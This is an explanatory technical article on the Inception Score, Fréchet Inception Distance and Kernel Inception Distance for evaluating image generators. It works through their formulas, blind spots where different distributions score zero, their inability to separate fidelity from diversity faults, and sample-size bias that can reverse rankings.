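# Inception Score, Fréchet Inception Distance and Kernel Inception Distance: what they measure in generated images and where they fail

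## How generated images are scored as a set

The Inception Score (IS), the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) and the Kernel Inception Distance (KID) are automatic measures of the quality of computer-generated images. They are used to evaluate generators, which are models that learn from a collection of images and then produce new ones of the same sort. To compute any of the three, a researcher has the generator produce a large set of images, often 50,000, passes each one through a neural network that classifies photographs, and reduces the outputs to one number for the whole set. Higher is better for IS, while lower is better for FID and KID. A paper that presents a new generator usually supports its claim of progress with one of these scores, most often the FID.

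### Generators, and why likelihood is a poor guide to them

Most of these generators are either generative adversarial networks (GANs) or diffusion models. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014) introduced the GAN, which consists of two networks trained together. The generator turns a vector of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives real and generated images and learns to tell them apart, and its output is used to improve the generator. Training a diffusion model involves adding noise to real images, step by step, until only noise remains, while a network learns to undo the steps. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it a little at a time.

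An older statistical method judges a model by how probable it makes a set of held-out real examples. The logarithm of that probability, the log-likelihood, was long the standard measure for generative models, according to the survey *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018). A GAN cannot provide it because the generator defines a probability distribution only implicitly. One can draw unlimited samples from the generator, but there is no formula for the probability of a given photograph.

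Researchers tried a workaround, the Parzen window estimate, which places a small Gaussian bump on each generated image, adds up the bumps, and measures the height of their sum at each held-out image. *Deep Generative Image Models using a Laplacian Pyramid of Adversarial Networks* (2015) used a version of this because nothing better was available, but acknowledged that it performs poorly in high dimensions. According to the 2018 survey, even for patches of 6 × 6 pixels the estimate needs a very large number of samples to come close to the true value.

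Diffusion models avoid this difficulty because one can compute their likelihood. But likelihood has a second problem that better computation can't fix. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) showed that for high-dimensional data, the log-likelihood, the Parzen estimate and the visual fidelity of samples are largely independent of one another. Suppose a model outputs pure noise 99 times in 100 and a sample from a good model the remaining time. It still assigns every image at least a hundredth of the probability that the good model does, so its log-likelihood per image is lower by at most ln 100, about 4.6. This difference is small because log-likelihoods of images with thousands of pixels commonly run to hundreds or thousands. Conversely, a generator that replays its training images makes perfect pictures but assigns practically no probability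 to any photograph outside the training set.

In *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) averaged the outputs of five diffusion models at every denoising step on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. The training loss and likelihood improved slightly, but the FID worsened from 4.79 for the individual models to 4.98 for the average. Likelihood therefore cannot substitute for FID, even where it is available, though this result does not show which measure better reflected the quality of the images.

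### Fidelity, diversity and novelty

Looking at generated images one at a time misses most of what can go wrong. Suppose three generators are trained on the same 10,000 photographs of dogs from 100 breeds.

- One draws all 100 breeds in every pose, but smears the eyes and now and then adds a fifth leg. It lacks **fidelity**: its individual images are not realistic.
- Another produces flawless golden retrievers and nothing else. It lacks **diversity**: its images cover only a sliver of the variety in the real ones. When a generator fails to produce whole kinds of image in this way, researchers speak of mode collapse.
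- The last returns its training photographs, perhaps slightly cropped. It lacks **novelty**, and the name for its fault is memorization.

Smeared eyes are visible when images are inspected one at a time. If a generator keeps producing similar golden retrievers, each image looks flawless, and the lack of variety is visible only when many are viewed together. Copied training photographs go unnoticed even then, because as a set they are as realistic and varied as the training data. Detecting them requires comparing the generated images with the training photographs.

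GANs are prone to mode collapse for a closely related reason. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) explained that an ordinary discriminator also processes images one at a time, so its signal doesn't push the generator to vary its outputs. Part of the paper's remedy was to let the discriminator examine several images in combination. Borji's 2021 update of the survey *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* points out that manual inspection is also a weak check on diversity, although it gives direct evidence of image quality, and that people can review only so many images while a model is still in development.

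IS, FID and KID score sets of images. *The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) stresses that FID is never a property of a single image. Because each metric gives one number for the whole set, it mixes different faults together. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three toy models: a good one, one whose samples cover the real data but often stray far from it, and one whose samples all lie close to the real data but leave much of it uncovered. A distance such as FID or KID can rank both faulty models below the good one, but nobody can tell from the number alone which fault a model has. Some researchers therefore report the faults separately. *M3-Score* (2026), for example, treats fidelity, memorization and coverage as separate axes for generators of radiology images.

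### Inception-v3 and its features

All three scores depend on Inception-v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds. The network takes an image of 299 × 299 pixels and passes it through many layers of learned filters. Near the end, a pooling layer averages each of the last filters' responses over the whole image, producing 2,048 numbers called the image's features. A final layer combines the features into one value per class, then converts those values into probabilities that add up to one.

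IS uses the class probabilities, while FID and KID use the 2,048 features, which retain information that the final layer discards. For example, two photographs of the same breed can have nearly identical class probabilities but rather different features. The distribution of the features is statistically awkward. They are never negative, and *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) reports that typically about 2% of them are exactly zero.

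These scores use a classifier instead of comparing pixels directly because pixel distances can be a poor measure of how similar two images look. If a close-up of a zebra's flank is shifted sideways by the width of one stripe, black falls on white and white on black, so the two pictures differ as much as they can at nearly every pixel, though any viewer would call them the same. Pixel by pixel, a plain grey rectangle is closer to the original than the shifted copy is. Bińkowski and colleagues remark that for complex natural images "pixel distances are of little value". The classifier's features depend much more on whether stripes are present than on exactly where they fall, which is roughly what Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) meant by calling them "vision-relevant" in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*.

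Using features instead of pixels also makes the covariance matrix, a table of how each number varies with every other, much smaller. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, so the matrix for a set of such images would have almost 39 billion entries. With 2,048 features, it has about 4.2 million, which an ordinary computer can handle easily.

The features come from training Inception-v3 to classify ImageNet photographs, and they may or may not suit faces, bedrooms or X-rays. Any trained network that turns images into features can replace Inception-v3. The usual alternatives are CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions, and DINOv2, which Meta trained on images without labels.

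### Reference sets and the datasets that recur

FID and KID compare generated images with a reference set of real images, while IS needs no reference set. For FID, the reference set is usually the generator's training set. Heusel and colleagues, for example, passed all the training images and 50,000 generated images through Inception-v3. Since the real images stay the same from one generator to the next, researchers can compute their statistics once and store them.

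Keeping the reference set the same across papers takes some work. *Training Denoising Models of Any Architecture Without Stored Images* (2026) used published reference statistics where they existed. Where they did not, it rebuilt the earlier training sets image for image, with all 202,599 images for the face dataset CelebA and 60,000 for another face dataset, FFHQ. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) reused an earlier paper's reference images and evaluation code.

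Some researchers prefer held-out images, which are real images the generator did not see in training. Bińkowski and colleagues, for instance, used the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. The choice can make little practical difference. *Holographic generative flows with AdS/CFT* (2026) compares generators of handwritten digits and reports that switching from training to held-out images moved the scores by a few tenths at most and changed no ranking. The contents of the reference set may matter more. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) argues that FID tends to behave well when the real images are concentrated in feature space, but can get worse as the samples improve when the real images are widely dispersed.

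Six datasets account for most of the published scores:

| Dataset | What it holds | Typical use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | About 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, plus 50,000 for validation | The main benchmark, usually at 256 × 256 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as ships and frogs | Small, quick experiments |
| CelebA | 202,599 pictures of celebrities' faces | Faces |
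| FFHQ | 70,000 faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr | Faces at high resolution |
| LSUN Bedrooms | About three million pictures of bedrooms | A single kind of scene |
| COCO | Everyday scenes with captions that people wrote | Generators that work from a text prompt |

### From 2016 to 2026

Each of the three scores first appeared in a paper about how to train GANs, as a way to show that the paper's method worked. In 2016, Salimans and colleagues first asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to distinguish generated images from real ones. The answers depended on the task's set-up and the workers' motivation, and they changed drastically once workers received feedback on their mistakes, which made them better at spotting flaws. Salimans and colleagues introduced IS as an automatic substitute. It rises when the classifier is confident about each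 image and the predicted classes vary across the set. The researchers advised computing it on a large number of images, such as 50,000, because it partly measures variety.

Heusel and colleagues objected in 2017 that IS takes no account of real images. A set of images with confident and varied class predictions scores well whatever the generator was supposed to imitate. Their FID compares the mean and covariance of the generated images' features with those of the real images' features.

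A year later Bińkowski and colleagues found two faults in FID. It assumes that the features follow a Gaussian distribution, which is impossible because they are never negative and are sometimes exactly zero. Its estimates are also biased, meaning that with a limited number of images their average differs from the true value. The same researchers proposed KID, which makes no Gaussian assumption and has an unbiased estimate. They also used it in training, reducing the learning rate of their GANs whenever KID stopped improving.

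KID did not replace FID. Dufour and colleagues call FID the "de facto arbiter" of image generation and write that a shift of half a unit reorders the leaderboard. They also say that FID has displaced IS. FID does have more authority, but IS still appears in results tables. On ImageNet, *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) and *One-Step Generative Modeling via Training Dynamics Action* (2026) compare their generators with competitors by both FID and IS, and *Deterministic Decomposition of Stochastic Generative Dynamics* (2026) reports all three scores. *AEGIS* (2026), a benchmark of AI-generated academic images, reports IS but cautions that it dates from the time of GANs and may be less sensitive for newer kinds of generator.

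The scores are also used well outside the standard benchmarks. *CrowdH-Edit* (2026) uses FID and KID to evaluate synthetic images of Hajj crowds made for crowd-counting research. A medical study, *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026), uses FID to measure how far successive generations of synthetic images drift from the original real ones. *DPImageBench* (2025) reports that most methods for generating images with formal privacy guarantees rely on FID and IS to show that their images are realistic.

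There is a reasonable case for using these scores. Razafindralambo and colleagues acknowledge the criticisms but defend automatic scores as a reproducible baseline, and often an indispensable one where large human studies are impractical. Dufour and colleagues attribute FID's persistence partly to "a decade of comparable numbers", which let developers compare a new generator with dozens of older ones without running those again. Computing the scores also costs less than paying human raters. The main expense is generating the images, and *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) warns that this becomes extreme when developers repeat the evaluation throughout a model's development.

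Researchers commonly use FID and KID to choose between models, and a misleading ranking can favour the worse one, as Chen (2026) notes in *What FID Hides*. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, computed the FID of ImageNet's validation photographs against its training photographs and got 1.68. Many recent generators have reported FIDs of about 1.5 or lower. Read literally, these scores mean that the generated images are closer to the training photographs than the validation photographs are, yet people can clearly tell the generated images from real ones.

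## What the three scores compute and what they cannot see

If images that people can tell from photographs get a better FID than real photographs do, the score must leave something out. Some information may be lost in Inception-v3, whose features retain only part of what is in a picture. The formula that reduces the network's outputs to one number loses the rest, and we can use algebra to find exactly what it discards.

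All three formulas contain averages over every image a generator could produce. In practice, researchers estimate these averages from a limited sample, which adds further error. The definitions and examples below assume unlimited images, so anything a score misses in them would still be missed with a larger sample.

### Inception Score

Call a generated image x and its class y. For each image, Inception-v3 outputs a list of 1,000 probabilities, p(y|x), one for each class. The average of these lists over all generated images is a single list, p(y), which shows how the generator's output divides among the classes. Salimans and colleagues wanted p(y|x) to be concentrated on one class or a few, and p(y) to be spread over many. Their score combines the two:

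IS = exp( E[ KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) ] )

E stands for the average over generated images. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one list of probabilities departs from another. It is the sum, over the 1,000 classes, of p(y|x) times the natural logarithm of p(y|x)/p(y). The divergence is zero when an image's list equals the average list. Salimans and colleagues added the exponential only to make the values easier to compare.

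Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, showed that the logarithm of IS is a familiar quantity from information theory, the mutual information between image and class. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so each divergence splits into a part with ln p(y|x) and a part with ln p(y). Averaging over the images turns the two parts into entropies:

ln IS = H(y) − H(y|x)

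Entropy, H, measures uncertainty and equals minus the sum of p ln p over a list of probabilities. It is zero when one class is certain and reaches ln 1,000, about 6.9, when all 1,000 classes are equally likely. H(y) is the uncertainty about a generated image's class before the classifier processes the image, and H(y|x) is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. The logarithm of IS is H(y) minus H(y|x).

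The range of the score follows at once. On average, looking at an image cannot increase the uncertainty about its class, so the difference is at least zero and IS is at least 1. H(y) cannot exceed ln 1,000 and H(y|x) cannot fall below zero, so IS is at most 1,000. (Barratt and Sharma point out that the most common code uses a version of the network with 1,008 outputs, which raises the ceiling slightly.)

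Two classes are enough to see how the score behaves. Suppose a classifier distinguishes only cats from dogs. Half of the generated images get probabilities of 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog, and the other half get the reverse, so p(y) is 0.5 for each. The divergence is the same for every image:

0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

IS is e to the power 0.368, about 1.445. If the classifier were completely certain about every image, the score would be 2, so the score can be read roughly as the number of classes the generator covers evenly and recognisably.

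If the generator draws only cats, each with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average list is also 0.9 and 0.1, so every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and IS is 1. More confident classifications would not raise the score, because the average list would change to match them. A generator that produces only grey fog, for which the classifier always returns 0.5 and 0.5, also scores 1. Intermediate scores are just as ambiguous. If every image were perfectly recognisable but only 12% were dogs, IS would be about 1.44, practically the same as for the balanced but less certain set above.

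Barratt and Sharma list two conditions for a perfect IS: all classes must be equally frequent, and the classifier must be certain about every image. A generator can meet both with one image per class. Heusel and colleagues reached the same conclusion by bounding the score of a set of m images. Since p(y) is the average of the m images' class probabilities, it is at least 1/m of p(y|x) for any one image, so the ratio p(y|x)/p(y), and therefore IS, is at most m. A set of up to 1,000 images reaches that limit if each belongs to a different class and the classifier assigns it to that class with probability one. A generator could thus repeat the same 1,000 images and score 1,000. Drawing golden retrievers in every pose and light would not raise its score, because variety within a class does not change the class probabilities.

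The Inception Score formula does not use real images, so real images need not score well. Barratt and Sharma show this with single numbers in place of images. The real data come equally from two overlapping bell curves centred on −1 and 1, and the classifier predicts as accurately as possible which curve a number came from. Its predictions are uncertain near zero and almost certain far from it. The ideal generator would therefore send half of its output to minus infinity and half to plus infinity, for a score of 2. Numbers spread evenly between −100 and 100 score above 1.9, while the real distribution scores below 1.25.

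The same reversal occurs with pictures. Bińkowski and colleagues evaluated eight GANs trained on LSUN Bedrooms, all of which had a higher IS than the real bedrooms, which scored 2.36. One had an FID of 293, compared with 2.5 for the real test images. ImageNet has no variety of bedroom classes, so the generators scored higher by producing images that differed from real bedrooms.

### Fréchet Inception Distance

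FID brings in the reference set, through the means and covariances of the features:

FID = ‖μ − μᵣ‖² + Tr( C + Cᵣ − 2(C Cᵣ)^½ )

Here μ is the list of 2,048 feature means for the generated images, and μᵣ is the same list for the reference set. The first term is the sum of the squared differences between them. C and Cᵣ are the two covariance matrices, with the variance of each feature on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of features elsewhere. Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The exponent ½ denotes a matrix square root, a matrix that gives the original when multiplied by itself.

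The formula looks less arbitrary in one dimension. Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, traces it to a 1957 paper by the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. Take two distributions of single numbers, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. Draw a number X from the first and a number Y from the second, and allow any scheme for pairing the draws that leaves each distribution as it was. The average squared gap within a pair is

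(μ₁ − μ₂)² + σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁σ₂ρ

where ρ is the correlation between X and Y. Only ρ depends on the pairing scheme. Fréchet's distance uses the scheme with the smallest gap, hence the largest correlation. With two Gaussians ρ can reach 1, by pairing low values with low values and high with high, and the last three terms then form a perfect square:

(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

For a single feature, suppose one Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, N(0, 1), and another has mean and standard deviation 0.5, N(0.5, 0.5²). The means differ by 0.5 and so do the standard deviations. FID adds the squares of these differences, giving 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Strictly speaking, FID is a squared distance.

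Dowson and Landau extended the formula to Gaussians in many dimensions, which is where the trace comes from. If the features are uncorrelated in both sets, the trace term is the sum of (σ₁ − σ₂)² over all features. If they are correlated, the term also depends on the orientation of each cloud of points. Suppose two clouds in the plane have the same centre, but one has a standard deviation of 2 horizontally and 1 vertically, while the other has 1 horizontally and 2 vertically. Their total variances are equal, but the trace term is (2 − 1)² + (1 − 2)² = 2.

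Heusel and colleagues started from the fact that two distributions are the same if every function in a sufficiently rich family has the same average under both. Polynomials can serve as that family. Their averages are the moments, which start with the means and continue with the averages of products of two features, of three, and so on. A complete comparison would need all of them, but Heusel and colleagues stopped after the second "for practical reasons". The reason was probably size, since a table for every combination of three features would have 8.6 billion entries, 2,048 times as many as the covariance matrix. They then assumed that the features follow a Gaussian, because it has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance and so adds the least further structure.

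Tests show that Inception features do not follow a Gaussian distribution. In *Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues ran three standard normality tests on the Inception features of 30,000 COCO images. Mardia's skewness test checks whether the distribution is lopsided, Mardia's kurtosis test checks whether points lie far from the centre as often as they would in a Gaussian, and the Henze–Zirkler test measures the distribution's overall distance from a Gaussian. All three rejected normality, with p-values too small for the computer to distinguish from zero. The kurtosis statistic was 19,023 standard deviations from the value expected for Gaussian data.

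That number is so large partly because 30,000 images make the test extremely sensitive. It corresponds to a departure of about 15% from the Gaussian value of the quantity that Mardia's test averages. The departure is real, but rejecting normality does not by itself show that FID ranks generators wrongly.

Wu reviews Gelbrich's 1990 proof that for any two distributions with given means and covariances, Gaussian or not, the smallest average squared gap is at least as large as the formula's value. FID can therefore understate how far apart two sets of features are, but never overstate it. Wu also reviews results showing that the formula is exact for some distributions that are far from Gaussian, such as two uniform distributions over ellipsoids, provided that both have the same shape apart from position and stretching. FID's accuracy therefore depends more on whether the real and generated features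 share a shape than on whether that shape is Gaussian. If their shapes differ, the formula does not measure that difference.

### Kernel Inception Distance

KID works with similarities between pairs of images. Let g and g′ be the feature vectors of two generated images, and r and r′ those of two real ones, all drawn independently. A kernel k gives the similarity of any two vectors, and KID is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

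KID = E[k(g, g′)] + E[k(r, r′)] − 2E[k(g, r)]

The first two terms are the average similarity among the generated images and the average similarity among the real images. The third term subtracts twice the average similarity between the two sets. If both sets have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and KID is zero. If images are more similar to others in their own set than to those in the other set, KID is positive.

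Bińkowski and colleagues chose the kernel

k(a, b) = (a·b/d + 1)³

where a·b is the dot product, the sum of the products of corresponding features, and d is the number of features, 2,048. The same kernel is the default polynomial kernel in scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. It has no settings to tune. A further reason was fairness: Bińkowski and colleagues were training GANs to minimise an MMD, and they wanted an evaluation that did not follow the training objective too closely.

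Expanding the cube shows what the kernel compares. For a single feature it is

(ab + 1)³ = 1 + 3ab + 3a²b² + a³b³

For independent draws, the average of a product is the product of the averages. Write m₁ for the average of the feature, m₂ for the average of its square and m₃ for the average of its cube. These are the raw moments. The term 3ab then contributes 3m₁² from the generated pairs, the corresponding square from the real pairs, and minus twice the cross-product, which together make 3(Δm₁)², where Δ stands for the difference between the two sets. The other terms work in the same way, and the constants cancel:

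KID = 3(Δm₁)² + 3(Δm₂)² + (Δm₃)²

For N(0, 1), the mean, average square and average cube are 0, 1 and 0. For N(0.5, 0.5²), the mean is 0.5, the average square is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and the average cube is 0.5³ + 3 × 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.5. Each of the three differs by 0.5, so KID is 3 × 0.5² + 3 × 0.5² + 0.5² = 1.75. This value is not comparable with the FID of 0.5 for the same pair because the two scores have different scales.

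Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, give the exact version for d features:

KID = (3/d)‖Δμ‖² + (3/d²)‖ΔM₂‖² + (1/d³)‖ΔM₃‖²

M₂ is the table of average products of every two features, M₃ is the table for every three, and the double bars again mean the sum of squared entries. The tables have d² and d³ entries, so dividing by those numbers turns each sum into an average. KID is therefore three times the average squared difference between feature means, plus three times the average for products of two features, plus the average for products of three. KIDs are so small because KID averages discrepancies over features, whereas FID adds them up. The best bedroom generator in Bińkowski and colleagues' comparison had an FID of 32 but a KID of 0.028. The identity also shows how KID avoids the practical obstacle that limited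 Heusel and colleagues to the first two moments. The kernel needs only a dot product for each pair of images, so KID compares all 8.6 billion third-order entries without building the table.

Bińkowski and colleagues describe KID as comparing skewness as well as mean and variance. It does, but its three terms do not measure these properties separately, because raw moments depend on where zero lies. If both Gaussians in the example move two units to the right, their means still differ by 0.5 and their spreads do not change, so FID remains 0.5. KID rises from 1.75 to 19.75, because squaring or cubing two large numbers widens the gap between them. Inception features are never negative, so a shift in their means affects all three terms.

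### Different distributions at distance zero

FID depends only on the mean and covariance, and KID only on the first three moments, so each gives a distance of zero for any two distributions that match in those moments. For example, the standard Gaussian, N(0, 1), and the uniform distribution on the interval from −√3 to √3 both have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, so the FID and KID between them are both zero.

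The standard Gaussian and the uniform distribution on [−√3, √3] are both symmetric around zero, so their means and third moments are zero. The variance of a uniform distribution is the square of its width divided by 12, which here is (2√3)²/12 = 1, the same as for the Gaussian. Because the first three moments agree, FID and KID are exactly zero. Yet about one Gaussian draw in twelve falls outside the interval, where the uniform distribution has no samples. The two distributions first differ in their fourth moment, which is 3 for the Gaussian and 1.8 for the uniform distribution.

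Four comparisons with N(0, 1) show how the two scores differ:

| Distribution | First three raw moments | FID | KID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N(0.5, 0.5²) | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| Uniform from −√3 to √3 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either −1 or 1, with equal chance | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential with mean 1, moved left by 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 4 |

The exponential distribution has a long tail on one side only, which affects KID through the third moment but does not affect FID. Whenever KID is zero, FID is zero too. This is because KID is a sum of squares, so it is zero only if the means and the average products of features agree, which makes the covariances agree as well. With unlimited images, KID therefore detects every difference that FID detects and some that it does not, although noise in a limited sample can hide the additional differences.

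Distributions over several features can also differ while sharing a mean and covariance. Vashist and colleagues compare a Gaussian with a distribution that has the same mean and covariance but is confined to a hypercube, a cube in any number of dimensions. They stress that replacing Inception-v3 with DINOv2 would not help, because the information is lost after the features are computed. Jayasumana and colleagues use an example that looks more like mode collapse. They compare a reference distribution, a round Gaussian cloud in the plane, with four smaller clouds placed above, below, left and right of its centre. As the four move outwards, each shrinks just enough to keep the overall covariance constant, until in the limit only four points remain. The Fréchet distance is zero throughout. KID is also zero, because both arrangements are symmetric about the centre and so all their third moments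 vanish.

Chen states that if a measure of discrepancy depends only on means and covariances and is zero when they agree, then every distribution with finite variances, not all zero, is at distance zero from some different distribution. If the distribution is not Gaussian, the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance is an example. If it is Gaussian, we can construct an example by starting at the mean and moving one standard deviation up or down each principal axis along which the distribution varies, choosing each direction by an independent fair coin toss. The resulting distribution has the same mean and covariance but cannot be Gaussian, because it contains only finitely many points. This proposition does not cover KID, but Chen notes that KID is zero whenever all moments up to the third agree.

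Adding another moment does not solve the problem. *Using Skew to Assess the Quality of GAN-generated Image Features* (2023) adds a skewness term to the Fréchet distance and proves that the result is still only a pseudometric, which means it can be zero for two different distributions. Its counterexample is a standard Gaussian and a mixture of two Gaussians that matches its mean, variance and skewness.

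In principle, a different kernel removes the blind spot. A kernel is characteristic if its MMD is zero only for identical distributions. *Hilbert space embeddings and metrics on probability measures* (2009) shows that the MMD for a polynomial kernel of degree two depends only on means and covariances, so that kernel is not characteristic. The cubic kernel isn't either, because its MMD depends only on moments up to the third. Jayasumana and colleagues recommend a Gaussian kernel, in which similarity falls off with the squared distance between two feature vectors. Its series expansion contains polynomial terms of every degree, so matching a finite set of moments cannot bring its MMD to zero. However, users must choose how fast similarity falls off, and Bińkowski and colleagues had wanted to avoid that kind of choice.

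These proofs show that the blind spots exist, but not that trained generators exhibit them. Chen gives evidence that the blind spots extend at least to realistic features. He constructed artificial feature vectors in two clusters, with the same mean and covariance as the Inception features of real CIFAR-10 images. With 25,000 vectors in each set, the FID from the real features was 2.00 for the clusters and 1.99 for a second set of real features. Both values would be zero with unlimited samples. Chen also produced images of visual noise that exploit the same blind spot. There is no particular reason to expect a generator trained in the ordinary way to match only the mean and covariance, but the risk grows if developers train it on FID directly or select it for a low FID.

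### Opposite faults, same number

FID and KID cannot tell a lack of fidelity from a lack of diversity, partly because both are symmetric, meaning that swapping the real and generated images does not change the score. Suppose that a feature follows N(0, 1) in real images and N(0, 0.5²) in generated ones. The generator lacks diversity because its range is too narrow, and FID is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. If the two distributions are swapped, the generator lacks fidelity because much of its output lies where real images are rare, but FID is still 0.25. KID is also the same in both cases.

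The ambiguity remains even if the reference set stays fixed. If the real standard deviation is 1, generators with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5 both have an FID of 0.25. KID compares average squares, so the pairs that tie are slightly different. Generators with variances of 0.5 and 1.5 both have a KID of 0.75.

Because FID uses 2,048 features, generated images can have too little variety in one respect and too much in another, and these faults add to the score instead of cancelling out. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, split FID into contributions from perpendicular directions in feature space, which sum exactly to the total. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image generator, with COCO as the reference set, the total was 14.6. One direction accounted for 24% of it, and along this direction the mean of the generated images was shifted towards simple compositions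 with a single subject. Along the next direction, which related to brightness, weather and whether a scene was indoors, the means coincided but the generated images had only 0.56 times the variance of the real ones. Along the third, related to food, they had 1.16 times the real variance.

Diffusion models often have an adjustable guidance strength, which pushes each image closer to what the user asked for but reduces variety. Chen generated images of six ImageNet classes with the diffusion model DiT-XL/2 at guidance strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Average FID and KID across the classes were lowest at 2 and rose on either side. To find out why, Chen also computed precision, the share of generated images whose features lie close to those of real ones, and recall, the share of real images whose features lie close to those of generated ones. At a strength of 1, recall averaged 0.75 but precision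 was only 0.4 to 0.65, so many images were unlike the real ones. At 8, precision was as high as 0.89 but recall fell as low as 0.025, so the generator had lost nearly all its variety. A developer who saw only a raised FID would not know whether to turn the guidance up or down.

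## Sample size: proofs and simulations

In practice, researchers put averages from a limited sample, perhaps 200 images or 50,000, into the formulas. This makes FID too high on average, even if the generator is perfect.

### Why FID comes out too high

Bińkowski and colleagues work out the simplest case, a single Gaussian feature. Suppose the generated and real values both come from N(0, 1), so the true FID is zero, and a researcher draws ten values from each. The two sample means will almost always differ, and because FID squares the difference, a gap in either direction raises the score. Each mean has a variance of 1/10, so the squared difference averages 1/10 + 1/10 = 0.2. The two sample standard deviations also differ by chance, and their squared difference averages 0.108. The expected FID is therefore about 0.31, even though the two distributions are identical. With 100 values in each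 set the expected FID is 0.03, and for larger sets it stays close to 3/n, where n is the number of values in each.

The estimate is also too high on average when the true FID is above zero. FID adds variances and subtracts a term that contains a square root. A sample variance is correct on average, but its square root is too small on average. For instance, variances of 0.5 and 1.5 average 1, while their square roots average 0.97. Underestimating the subtracted term makes the FID estimate too high. The same argument holds for covariance matrices.

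For a single feature, the bias is negligible at 50,000 images. But with 2,048 features, FID requires estimating about 2.1 million variances and covariances, and the errors in all of them add to the score. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* proves that for Gaussian features and an exactly known reference, the bias can grow in proportion to d²/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of generated images. If a generator perfectly reproduces 2,048 uncorrelated features with variance one, the paper's expansion gives an expected FID of about 21 at 50,000 images. Errors in the means account for only 0.04 of that.

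Inception features have smaller variances, so their bias is smaller, but it shrinks with n in much the same way. Chen's FID of 1.99 between two sets of real CIFAR-10 images used 25,000 images per set. With 2,000 per set, 12.5 times fewer, the FID was 24.3, about 12 times as high.

Small samples also make the estimated covariance matrix singular, which means that it has zero variance in at least one direction in feature space. The deviations of n images from their mean span at most n − 1 directions, so this happens with 2,048 images or fewer. With 200 images, the matrix has zero variance in at least 1,849 directions, although real images vary along them. The formula still returns a number, but Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *MIND* that a singular matrix causes numerical trouble as well as statistical error.

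### Reversed rankings

The bias in FID depends on the generator, so it can rank two generators in the wrong order. Suppose the reference is N(0, 1) and two generators supply ten values each. One matches the reference, so its true FID is 0. The other has a standard deviation of 0.9, so its true FID is 0.01. By Bińkowski and colleagues' formula, the expected estimates are 0.155 for the perfect generator and 0.140 for the narrower one. The narrower one gets the better score because its sample mean and standard deviation fluctuate less.

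This gives an advantage to a generator that has lost a little diversity. When Chen shrank the Inception features of 2,500 real images by 10% towards their mean, their FID against another 2,500 real images improved from 19.50 to 19.43. In another of Chen's experiments, with 200 images per set and the features reduced to 128 dimensions, FID was worse for a severely shrunken set than for a mildly shrunken one in only 27% of the comparisons.

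Bińkowski and colleagues also simulated a more realistic case. They drew 2,048-dimensional Gaussian vectors and set every negative entry to zero, which gives a distribution fairly similar to that of Inception features. Before this step, one simulated generator had means that were too low, and the other had the right means but the wrong covariances.

| Artificial generator | True FID | Average estimate at 50,000 samples | Average estimate at 100,000 samples |
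| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong means | 1123.0 | 1133.7 | 1128.0 |
| Wrong covariances | 1114.8 | 1136.2 | 1126.4 |

The generator with the wrong covariances has the lower true FID. But at 50,000 samples its bias is 21.4, twice the other's 10.7, and it ranked worse in all 100 repetitions. At 100,000 samples the ranking was correct in all 100. The example is contrived, since the true values differ by less than 1% and both are far above the FID of any useful generator, but it shows that the usual 50,000 images do not guarantee a correct ranking.

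The FID ranking of trained generators can also change with sample size. In *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, Chong and Forsyth (2019) trained two GANs with the same architecture and found that which one had the better FID depended on the number of images sampled. They concluded that researchers should never compare generators by FID at any finite number of images.

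That advice now looks too strict for good generators tested on equal numbers of images. *Sample-Optimal Estimation* measured the error of plain FID for seven ImageNet generators, including GANs, diffusion models and autoregressive models. At 50,000 images the error averaged 0.63, with a standard deviation of only 0.03 across the seven, so most of the bias cancels when these generators are compared with one another. The bias is unlikely to reverse a lead of 0.5, though it could reverse one of 0.05. Unequal sample sizes are a much bigger danger. At 10,000 images the average error was 3.59, so scoring one generator on 10,000 images and another on 50,000 raises the first one's FID by about 3 relative to the second's.

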